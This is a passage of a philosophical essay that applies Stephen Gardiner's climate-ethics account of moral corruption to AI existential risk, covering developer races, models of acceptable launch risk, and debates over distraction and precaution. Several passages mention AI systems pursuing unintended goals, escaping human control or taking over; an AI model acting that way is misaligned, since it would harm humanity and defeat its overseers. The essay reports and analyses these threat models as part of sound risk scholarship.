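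The word "corruption" also covers two different problems here, outside pressure and distorted reasoning. Suppose the county's largest employer tells Harris that it will leave if he raises taxes to pay for the barrier. Harris says publicly that the town needs the barrier but that he can't risk losing 2,000 jobs. He has distorted nothing, so arguing with his reasoning won't get the barrier built. The county needs money from elsewhere, or a law that stops companies from pressuring counties by threatening to move to another one. Harris becomes morally corrupt only if he takes the easier course of deciding that the town was never in danger.

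Fritsch concedes that people can pass costs to later generations under any economic system, but argues that some systems make this much more likely. Neither his paper nor Gardiner's reply measures how much more likely. Comparing similar state-owned and private energy companies would help. If both kinds delayed action equally, private ownership would explain less than Fritsch thinks.

### Does the diagnosis discourage people?

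Hourdequin worries that Gardiner's pessimism could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. One of her students found his analysis "cathartic", but others agreed that ethical appeals had failed and so turned to a view Gardiner rejects, the legal scholar David Weisbach's claim that climate policy has to rely on self-interest. On some versions of this view, poor countries badly exposed to climate change might have to pay rich ones to cut emissions.

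Gardiner finds the students' conclusion perplexing, because he thinks self-interest causes the problem. Weisbach holds that no government could justify closing a working power plant early. But he also says that existing infrastructure will use up most of the emissions compatible with even a 50 per cent chance of staying below 2°C. A policy that ruled out such closures would therefore make the usual climate goals almost impossible to meet.

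This is a strong reply to Weisbach but only a partial one to Hourdequin, because she worried that her students would give up on ethics, and the reply shows only that they shouldn't. Her evidence comes from a handful of students, and finding out how common the reaction is would take a proper study. The risk also makes the theory harder to test, because if people who accept the diagnosis stop trying, policy will fail as Gardiner predicted, and the failure will look like further proof of his theory.

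Hourdequin doesn't want Gardiner to withdraw his diagnosis, which can be true even if it is discouraging. She thinks people should treat it as describing a condition they can improve, so it matters whether his own remedy could work.

### A constitutional convention for future generations

Gardiner first proposed the remedy in *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014). Delegates from around the world would design institutions that protect later generations, and climate change would be only one of their subjects. *Motivating (or Baby-Stepping Toward) a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generation* (2019) compares the idea to the American convention of 1787 and says its task is to close a "governance gap". In *Guidelines for a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generations* (2024), Gardiner argues that humanity is in "institutional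 denial" about how badly its institutions handle such problems.

Gardiner has not said in detail what the new institutions would be. In *We Never Had Paris*, he suggests they might work with national governments through checks and balances, and that the convention could develop alongside the Paris process without officially replacing it.

Schmidtz and Shahar doubt that anyone could enforce the outcome. The United Nations Charter forbids countries to invade one another, but when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other governments still had to choose how to respond. The General Assembly repeatedly condemned the invasion, but the war continued. Schmidtz and Shahar ask whether a global constitution would do any better at making China, India or the United States control their emissions. Gardiner's 2026 reply doesn't answer this directly.

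The philosopher Bourban (2026), in *Climate Policy after Paris*, objects that time is too short. He once hoped to repurpose the Paris regime but now considers that insufficient and wants to concentrate on action by national and local governments. Gardiner answers that the American convention took only a few months and that its constitution was in force within a few years. He sees no reason not to pursue both plans, and points out that cities, companies and national governments have tried for decades without cutting emissions nearly fast enough.

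Gardiner is right that Bourban's plan has a poor record, but he should hold his own plan to the same standard. Twelve years after he proposed the convention, governments have not called one. His comparison with the American convention of 1787 is also weak, as he partly admits when he calls the resemblance vague. The American delegates came from a few neighbouring states that had just fought a war on the same side. Gardiner wants a fairer and more inclusive process than theirs, which would probably be slower.

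The convention would also face the problem it is meant to solve. People alive now would choose the delegates. Governments could also celebrate the meeting and then give the new body no power, which would make the convention another shadow solution.

Whether new rules could work depends partly on why the present generation does too little. If people mostly don't care about the future, they will not vote to bind themselves. But if many do care and existing institutions ignore this, as Gardiner believes, new rules could make a large difference. The binding vote succeeded in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, which gives him some support, although the researchers enforced the result.

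A country could try the idea on a smaller scale by giving a national body for future generations the power to delay laws that would place large burdens on them. If governments let such a body delay popular laws, that would be evidence that Gardiner's remedy can work, and it would also show that the present generation is less prone to tyranny than he fears.

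## Does AI risk create the same temptations?

Gardiner names artificial intelligence as a plausible perfect moral storm, but his climate papers don't develop the comparison. The most relevant danger here is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many researchers fear that AI systems far more capable than people could pursue goals nobody intended, and that people would be unable to stop them.

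### Where the comparison works

Like fossil fuels, AI brings benefits early. A company can earn money from a new system within weeks of releasing it, and its customers get useful work done straight away. If a much later system causes a disaster, many of the people who enjoyed these benefits may already be dead.

Most of the possible loss from AI would fall on people who don't yet exist. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) cites an estimate that 10,000 trillion people could still live on Earth, more than a million for each person alive today. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8,000 lives if we count only people alive today, and 10 billion if we also count future people. Häggström is wary of taking calculations with such tiny probabilities literally.

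Extinction differs from climate damage because it would leave no later generations to suffer. In the Pure Intergenerational Problem, every generation exists and lives with the damage its predecessors left. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost anything, so Gardiner's theoretical obstacle is even larger for AI than for the climate. The comparison is closer if humanity survives but permanently loses control to AI systems, because later generations would exist and suffer the harm.

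Competition can also trap developers in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the heads of two companies each value their own life at 100 and the rewards of building a more powerful system at 3. Each system adds 2 percentage points to the risk that everyone dies, an expected loss of 2 for each of them. If both build, each gains 3 and loses 4, leaving each 1 worse off than if neither had built. But each is better off by 1 if he builds, whatever the other does. So both build, even though they face the same danger as everyone else.

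An enforceable agreement would solve their problem, as it would for the two countries with factories, but the institutions needed for one are weak. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a leading developer could pause on its own, but only until its rivals caught up, which would probably take a few months. If one government imposed a pause, the work might move abroad or into the military. An international ban without tight enforcement would leave development to states that refused to join or secretly cheated.

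### Would decision-makers be risking their own lives?

A 60-year-old minister who approves a coal plant will not live to see most of the damage, but an executive of the same age who releases a dangerous AI system could die along with everyone else. If that danger is close, selfishness alone might make the executive careful. Häggström now considers future lives an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI, since the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. In his 2026 post *Full speed ahead*, he mentions that he is 58 and worries that AI could keep him from reaching 65.

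The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks dangerous systems may be very close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They roughly mean AI so capable that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without it. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

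Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecaster's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of this happening by November.

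There are good reasons to treat the new dates cautiously. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had failed. One of their simpler methods still gave mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported little change in their expectations. They have also made the opposite mistake of overestimating progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent.

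Other forecasters disagree about the dates. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, before METR published its estimate, the philosopher Toby Ord argued for "broad timelines", meaning forecasts spread over a wide range of dates, and thought transformative AI was probably a decade away. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several reactions to METR's estimate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes many sceptics.

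Even if Ord's decade is right, most of today's decision-makers will probably live to see the result. These forecasts therefore lack the long delay that Gardiner considers so important in the climate case. There would be such a delay if dangerous systems were fifty years away, or if people lost control so gradually that only their grandchildren noticed.

People sometimes take a risk even when they would share the harm. Before physicists tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, some of them worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. Häggström recounts that three physicists judged this very unlikely, though their report called for further work. The organisers went ahead, although they would have died with everyone else if that judgement had been wrong.

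### How much risk would selfish people accept?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die eventually, most within decades, and superintelligence might find a cure for ageing.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone as soon as someone launches it. Launching it then gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97 per cent.

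The result depends heavily on the prospect of very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. Many people also care less about years in the distant future. If they discount future years at 3 per cent a year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit for the 1,400-year case falls to about 44 per cent.

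The simple sum also treats every extra year as equally valuable. This implies that people should be indifferent to a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. Bostrom accepts that few would take this bet, and his later models account for this reluctance.

He also considers what happens if people can wait. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but about 2.5 per cent of the people who might have benefited die in the meantime. His formula for the best launch date implies that people who care only about their own remaining years should wait until the risk falls to:

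(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m₁* is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the answer is 19 per cent. If the risk started at 20 per cent, people would wait only about eight months.

Old and young people would choose different launch dates. On the same assumptions, someone who expects to live another 10 years should launch once the risk falls to 48 per cent, while someone who expects another 70 should wait until it reaches 11 per cent. If the risk started at 20 per cent, the older person would launch at once and the younger one would wait more than five years. Bostrom notes that people who are ill or poor also have more reason to hurry, and that a grandparent might accept a delay for a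 grandchild's sake.

His calculation weakens the argument that selfishness would make decision-makers careful. An executive who expects AI to save him from old age may have a selfish reason to accept a risk that would otherwise terrify him. But he would also be accepting it for eight billion other people, without asking them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car, but who asks his passengers first.

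The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new system separately. If developers released 35 systems that each carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance that at least one caused extinction would be slightly above half.

**Money is a weaker temptation than longer life.** In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) models whether society should use an AI system that would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone at the start. How much risk is worth taking depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer.

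| How quickly extra spending loses its value | Highest acceptable risk for faster growth alone | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones prefers the lower two rows, because in the top row people would accept almost any risk short of certain death for unlimited wealth. In the lower two, even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk much above 7 per cent, because there is a limit to how much people can benefit from wealth. His model sets no such limit on the benefit of longer life. He also notes that rich people should be less willing than poor people to risk their lives for growth. A billionaire at an AI company therefore has little selfish reason to risk extinction for more money, but might still risk it for another century of life.

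### What changes when later generations count?

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse this approach all things considered, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. He says in the paper that the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself, but suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. Häggström considers this an argument for speeding up AI development, a position he calls "abhorrent".

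Jones tests his model with more weight on the future. If AI brings wealth but not longer life, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would destroy an endless future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because the model then includes an enormous benefit to later generations, who would live longer too and whose population would grow faster.

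Jones also gives a simpler version. Suppose the same number of people are born each year, and AI would double how long they live. The world would then contain twice as many people at any time. Someone who wanted to maximise total welfare and gave it equal weight whenever people lived would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent.

Both results assume a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait if the risk can be reduced. Later generations could then have the longer lives without taking the original risk, and they would lose very little from the delay.

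Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, but that humanity also faces a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would remove. A planner who cared about all later generations would mainly want to maximise humanity's chance of survival.

| Whose interests decide the date | Wait | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives |
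|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, if success gives them 1,400 years | 8 months | 19% | 81% |
| People alive now, if success gives them 60 years | 11 years | 6% | 93% |
| All later generations | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |

About half the people alive today would die during the 29-year wait. If success would have given them 1,400 years, each would lose about 430 years of expected life compared with waiting eight months. Nearly all the loss from this caution would fall on people alive now, while most of the benefit would go to people not yet born. Gardiner's account centres on this conflict, which arises here even though the living would share the danger.

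The figures are invented, and the conflict shrinks if AI offers less. If a launch promised living people only money, most would have good selfish reasons to wait. The temptation also disappears for anyone who doesn't believe that AI will extend life. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. Binder adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. A safer system may tempt people to launch it when they would otherwise have waited.

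An agreement between developers could therefore become a shadow solution if leaders announced that it had made AI safe for humanity. A treaty that ended the race but allowed a launch once the risk fell to 19 per cent would still expose later generations to a risk about twenty times the level they would choose.

### Kaas on moral complacency

Handing decisions to AI can cause moral problems even when there is no risk of extinction. In *The perfect technological storm*, the philosopher Kaas (2024) argues that three problems combine to produce "moral complacency", a state in which people give up responsibility for decisions they make with AI. These are that people can't see how a system reached its answer, that they trust machines too much, and that it is unclear who should answer for a mistake.

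Suppose a housing officer uses an AI system to decide which families need a flat most urgently. It puts one family near the bottom of the list, and she can't find out why. She assumes the ranking reflects something she missed. If the family later complains, she can blame the company that built the system, and the company can blame the council's data. Hidden reasoning and unclear responsibility reinforce each other, since she can't check how the system reached its ranking and has little reason to try if nobody will hold her to account.

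Kaas borrows a distinction between reckoning, or skill at calculation, and judgement, which requires ethical commitment. He thinks AI systems are extraordinarily good at reckoning but lack judgement. Better systems may make this kind of complacency more tempting. The more often the officer finds the system right about the facts, the easier it is to defer to it on the moral question of who deserves help first.

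This argument is mainly about relying on AI systems and doesn't depend on a conflict between generations. The family waiting for a flat is alive now and can complain. The officer may simply be inattentive or overworked. She comes closer to Gardiner's moral corruption if she welcomes the system's answer because it spares her a painful decision.

Over a longer period, however, the same habit could pass a burden to later generations. If officials save time by leaving more decisions to AI, their successors may inherit institutions that nobody knows how to run without it. The officials would benefit immediately, without having to risk their lives. In that respect, a gradual loss of control fits Gardiner's model better than a sudden catastrophe.

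## Which mechanisms are visible in arguments about AI risk?

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction and people who doubt it often accuse each other of faults on Gardiner's list. Doubters say talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing. Their opponents call them complacent, or say they demand an impossible standard of proof. Both sides should face the same tests: whether they examine welcome and unwelcome arguments with equal care, whether they can name evidence that would change their minds, and whether they say the same things in private as in public.

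The evidence may show that a mechanism is operating, make this plausible without ruling out innocent explanations, or fail to support the claim. Even a mechanism that is clearly operating is moral corruption only if people's wishes help to explain it.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that extinction makes such good headlines that it diverts attention from immediate problems. They list biased algorithms, convincing false statements by AI systems, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. They cite a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders dominate the ethical debate, because their companies profit from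 AI.

Jecker and colleagues recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside other concerns. They also suggest that it may be a double standard to halt AI development over extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. Someone who fears AI avoids this double standard if she also supports work on those dangers, or can explain why AI is more likely to end humanity. Jecker and colleagues simply assume that the other dangers are at least as likely to do so.

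They offer less evidence that anyone's attention has moved. They cite a poll in which most of 1,600 scientists reported near-term worries, such as AI making fraud easier. But the poll was about AI in scientific research, so it reveals little about what scientists think of extinction. They also note that the philosopher William MacAskill accepts that concern for the far future is a reason to move some resources away from present problems. His remark shows that some people want such a shift, but not that it has happened.

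In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. He thinks regulators need to deal with both kinds of risk, partly because choices made now may limit what people can do later. He calls the quarrel between the two camps itself an unnecessary distraction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In one version, this talk creates hype, the hype attracts investment, and the investment draws attention away from present harms. Each step needs evidence. The success of ChatGPT may have caused both the fear and the investment, rather than the fear causing the investment. Another version holds that AI companies use talk of extinction to steer public debate towards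 the future, but the companies have also recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

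In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
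|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
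| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such fall. People in that experiment also thought AI both more able and more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

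Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Some people worried about extinction have been less careful. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Readers who accept this should ask whether they would have overlooked the negative result in the second experiment if they had disliked the study's conclusion. Jecker and colleagues' use of the poll of scientists raises the same question about the other side.

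The experiments also measured only concern, not attention. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people kept worrying about climate change but paid less attention to it, and something similar could happen with AI. A person may still rate biased algorithms as a serious problem just after reading about extinction, while newspapers, regulators and charities spend less time on algorithmic bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show how institutions set their agendas and spend their money.

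Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that critics blame legislation such as SB 1047 for steering American debate towards speculative threats. SB 1047 was a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. Researchers could test the critics' claim by comparing hearings, budgets and new laws on AI bias or privacy before and after 2023, when warnings about extinction became prominent. If work on these present harms grew more slowly only where legislators took up extinction risk, the critics would have a much stronger case.

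The claim that extinction talk makes the public less concerned about present harms is therefore unsupported. Such talk could plausibly distract institutions, but this has not been shown. The reverse claim, that talk of present harms makes people less concerned about extinction, is also unsupported. *Nature*'s editors openly asked people to change the subject from extinction to present harms, but there is no good evidence that people did so.

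### Will a rival build it anyway?

Some people who accept that AI is dangerous still want to build it, arguing that a rival will do so anyway. This is selective attention if they focus on the rival and ignore their other reasons for taking the risk.

The race to develop AI is real. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes among its risks the possibility that companies or states competing for an advantage will release unsafe systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are sceptical about AI causing extinction. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that adversaries can match the most advanced systems within months. The main techniques are well known, and AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched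 uranium that nuclear weapons require. Bostrom, who takes the risk of extinction much more seriously, also thinks that rivals would catch up with a leading developer within months. Since the two sides disagree about extinction but agree about this, neither is likely to have invented the race to suit its conclusions.

A government may also have good reason to fear what a hostile state would do with powerful AI. Even if both countries' systems were equally safe, it could reasonably prefer not to be at the other state's mercy.

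Narayanan and Kapoor are less convinced that countries will race to the point of neglecting safety. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a country that uses AI carelessly suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. This is a good argument about accidents with local effects, but it doesn't apply to a system that could escape human control and harm everyone, a danger they consider speculative.

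**Building first lowers the total risk only if the rival then stops.** Suppose a rival is certain to build a system with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A more careful company could build one first, with a risk of 5 per cent. If the rival then stops, the total risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent. But if the rival carries on, and the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5 per cent.

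Let *d* be the probability that the rival gives up. If the company builds, the risk is 14.5 − 9.5*d* per cent, which is below 10 per cent only when *d* is above about 47 per cent. If the competition also makes the rival hurry, so that the rival's system carries a 15 per cent risk, *d* has to be above about 65 per cent.

A rival who will "build it anyway" won't give up just because a careful company builds the system too, so the argument needs another step. The company might reply that its system could protect people from the rival's, or that leading the industry would let it influence safety rules. Either reply could be right, but each needs its own evidence, which people who mention only the rival never have to provide.

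Gardiner's criticism of climate bargaining models suggests a similar problem in arguments about an AI race, though he does not discuss such races in his climate papers. A minister who says that her country must beat another treats each country as a single agent that speaks for all its citizens, including those not yet born. She might accept the same risks without a rival, because she and her voters would receive the benefits early while later generations would bear much of the loss. Treating the country as a single agent hides this conflict and makes the race seem to explain every risk her government takes.

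In the earlier launch example, living people who hoped for very long lives would accept a far higher risk of extinction than a planner who counted all later generations. Ending the race would not remove this disagreement, but someone who talks only about the race can avoid discussing it.

People who use the race argument to justify AI development should say what they would do if every rival stopped. A developer whose only reason for hurrying is the competition would slow down and support an agreement that others could check and enforce. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) reported in September that the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown. Opponents may have doubted that anyone could enforce one, which is consistent with the race argument. But some may have thought the danger small or expected to win, in which case competition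 was not their main reason for going ahead.

Developers do face real competition. Talk of a race plausibly also hides a conflict between present and future people, as Gardiner thinks the usual climate model does. We would need more evidence to show that people favour the race argument because it hides this conflict, such as a developer saying he is racing reluctantly while privately opposing any agreement to stop.

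### How much proof should doubters demand?

Price's title, *Big bang, low bar*, states his main principle. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The earlier sea-wall calculation follows the same logic.

His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in its rockets might fail in freezing weather. Managers at their company first accepted the advice, then overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

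Price argues that AI should be much safer than that, because eight billion lives may depend on it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. He argues that people need to be extremely confident before they set the concern aside, because wrongly dismissing it would be far worse than wrongly investigating it. He doesn't claim that AI will cause extinction.

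Price accepts that it is reasonable in general to worry that the principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster with a tiny probability, but replies that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction.

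Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already nearly settled, so the true chance was close to either 0 or 100 per cent, and further measurements could reveal which. Narayanan and Kapoor think that catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' intentions, is similar. The true risk may be zero, and research could help establish whether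 it is.

That is a reason to do the research, and to wait for it if it will finish in time, but not to treat a 2 per cent risk as zero. If astronomers had expected to learn the asteroid's path only a week before impact, governments would have had to prepare without knowing whether it would hit. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise argues against labelling a risk speculative and then giving it low priority.

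**When a precaution could make things worse.** Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument, which is that precautions can do harm. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, many services will depend on the same systems, and one flaw could affect them all. Fewer independent researchers will be able to study the systems, and power will be more concentrated. In the sea-wall example, this would mean that the proposed repairs might weaken the wall. We could then no longer decide whether to make them from the size of the possible flood alone.

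Their 2026 essay sets a higher bar for a measure the more it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They still support early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, rules requiring companies to report incidents, and stronger defences in hospitals and power grids, because these would help whether or not AI proves exceptionally dangerous.

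This doubt seems open to evidence. The 2025 essay says that its authors tried to make predictions that could show whether they were wrong, and it advises policymakers to be ready to change course. Its description of AI's impact on real-world software engineering as apparently modest is already out of date. By September 2026, AI was writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Their expectation of slow change in the wider economy has held up better. Their 2026 essay still cited average economic growth and unemployment below 5 per cent in the United States.

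Price's principle is partly compatible with their policies, because he explains when a danger deserves serious attention but not which precaution would reduce it. *Nature*'s editorial is more vulnerable to his criticism, because it dismissed warnings from leading scientists as "fearmongering narratives". Price suggests that its editors overlooked the principle, and does not accuse them of bad motives.

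In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether AI companies might manufacture doubt about AI risk, as the tobacco industry did about smoking. He distinguished scepticism that aims to understand a question better from scepticism that serves some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He found little of the second kind at the time. Doubters were not running advertising campaigns, and few attacked the scientists who disagreed with them. He did see hints of such scepticism among academics who wanted to protect their field's reputation and among executives who had reason to fear regulation.

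Baum thought that such a campaign could work better for AI than it had for cigarettes. Many of the experts who understand the technology best also build it, whereas few lung cancer researchers made cigarettes. Nobody can safely run a full test of a system that might kill everyone, so honest doubt will last a long time, and others can exploit it. Some AI companies also run the search engines and social networks where people look for information.

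He also considered the opposite possibility, that companies would express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation. Public statements since then fit the tobacco comparison badly. In 2023 leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whereas no cigarette company would have signed a similar statement about lung cancer in 1954.

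Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They describe "strategic ignorance", meaning that writers leave out social complexity and objections from other disciplines. If they are right, some people who warn of extinction also protect their views from unwelcome evidence. But a review of published papers can show what writers leave out more easily than why. Their review also covers only journal articles found in two academic databases in September 2024, while earlier work they cite found that books, blogs and commentaries dominate the debate.

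Blanket dismissals such as *Nature*'s are plausible examples of unreasonable doubt. The evidence here does not support the same charge against Narayanan and Kapoor, or the claim that companies have organised a tobacco-style campaign of doubt about extinction.

### Are people complacent or deluded about AI?

In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) accuses governments and the public of neglecting AI risk compared with climate change. He notes that climate change has a treaty, a permanent scientific panel and large budgets, while AI has voluntary commitments and a few underfunded safety institutes. He calls this imbalance "the path of least resistance" and thinks those who say everything is fine should have to prove it. Chatonsky invests in AI companies, so his argument does not obviously serve his business interests.

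People can neglect a risk without being complacent about it. A voter who has never thought about losing control of AI is inattentive, and one who has studied the arguments and thinks the risk is negligible may be mistaken. But a minister is complacent if she points to voluntary commitments and stops asking whether they work. Chatonsky's comparison also sets a fairly low standard, since Gardiner regards the climate treaty itself as a source of complacency.

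Davies and Roy-Stang, cognitive scientists at Carleton University, describe in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025) several habits of thought that could distort people's judgement of AI:

- **Availability.** People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so they may underestimate the risk. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overestimate it.
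- **Repetition.** People tend to believe claims they hear often. Repeated predictions of doom could frighten them without good reason, and repeated advertisements could convince them that an unsafe product is safe.
- **Neglect of base rates.** People give too little weight to how often similar projects have succeeded. They may therefore misjudge how soon developers will build a very powerful system, or how hard it will be to make one safe.

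All three biases can push people towards either fear or reassurance, so a critic who uses such a list only to explain why his opponents are wrong is being selective. Davies and Roy-Stang mostly infer the biases from research on other subjects, and they recommend experiments to test whether the biases affect judgements about AI as predicted.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ask why warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. For example, if a system's abilities double every four months, they reach 64 times their starting level after two years. Someone who noticed the first doubling and expected the same absolute gain every four months would predict only seven times the starting level. But this prediction shows a bias only if growth continues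 at that rate, and many exponential trends slow down.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people, and argue that public concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. A campaigner who starts with these harms should check that she isn't pandering. She isn't if they worry her too, but if she cares only about extinction and hides this because jobs attract more support, she fails the test of saying the same things in private as in public.

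**Wishful thinking.** *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their first essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Its author admits to sharing the wish. The suggestion is a fair warning to readers, but it doesn't refute the essay. The same suspicion could apply to people who expect superintelligence soon, since some of them hope it will cure ageing.

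An experiment like Thaler's on political news could help distinguish these wishes from honest disagreement. If doubters trusted an unknown source only when it reported slow AI progress, and believers only when it reported fast progress, that would suggest that wishes were influencing both groups' judgement.

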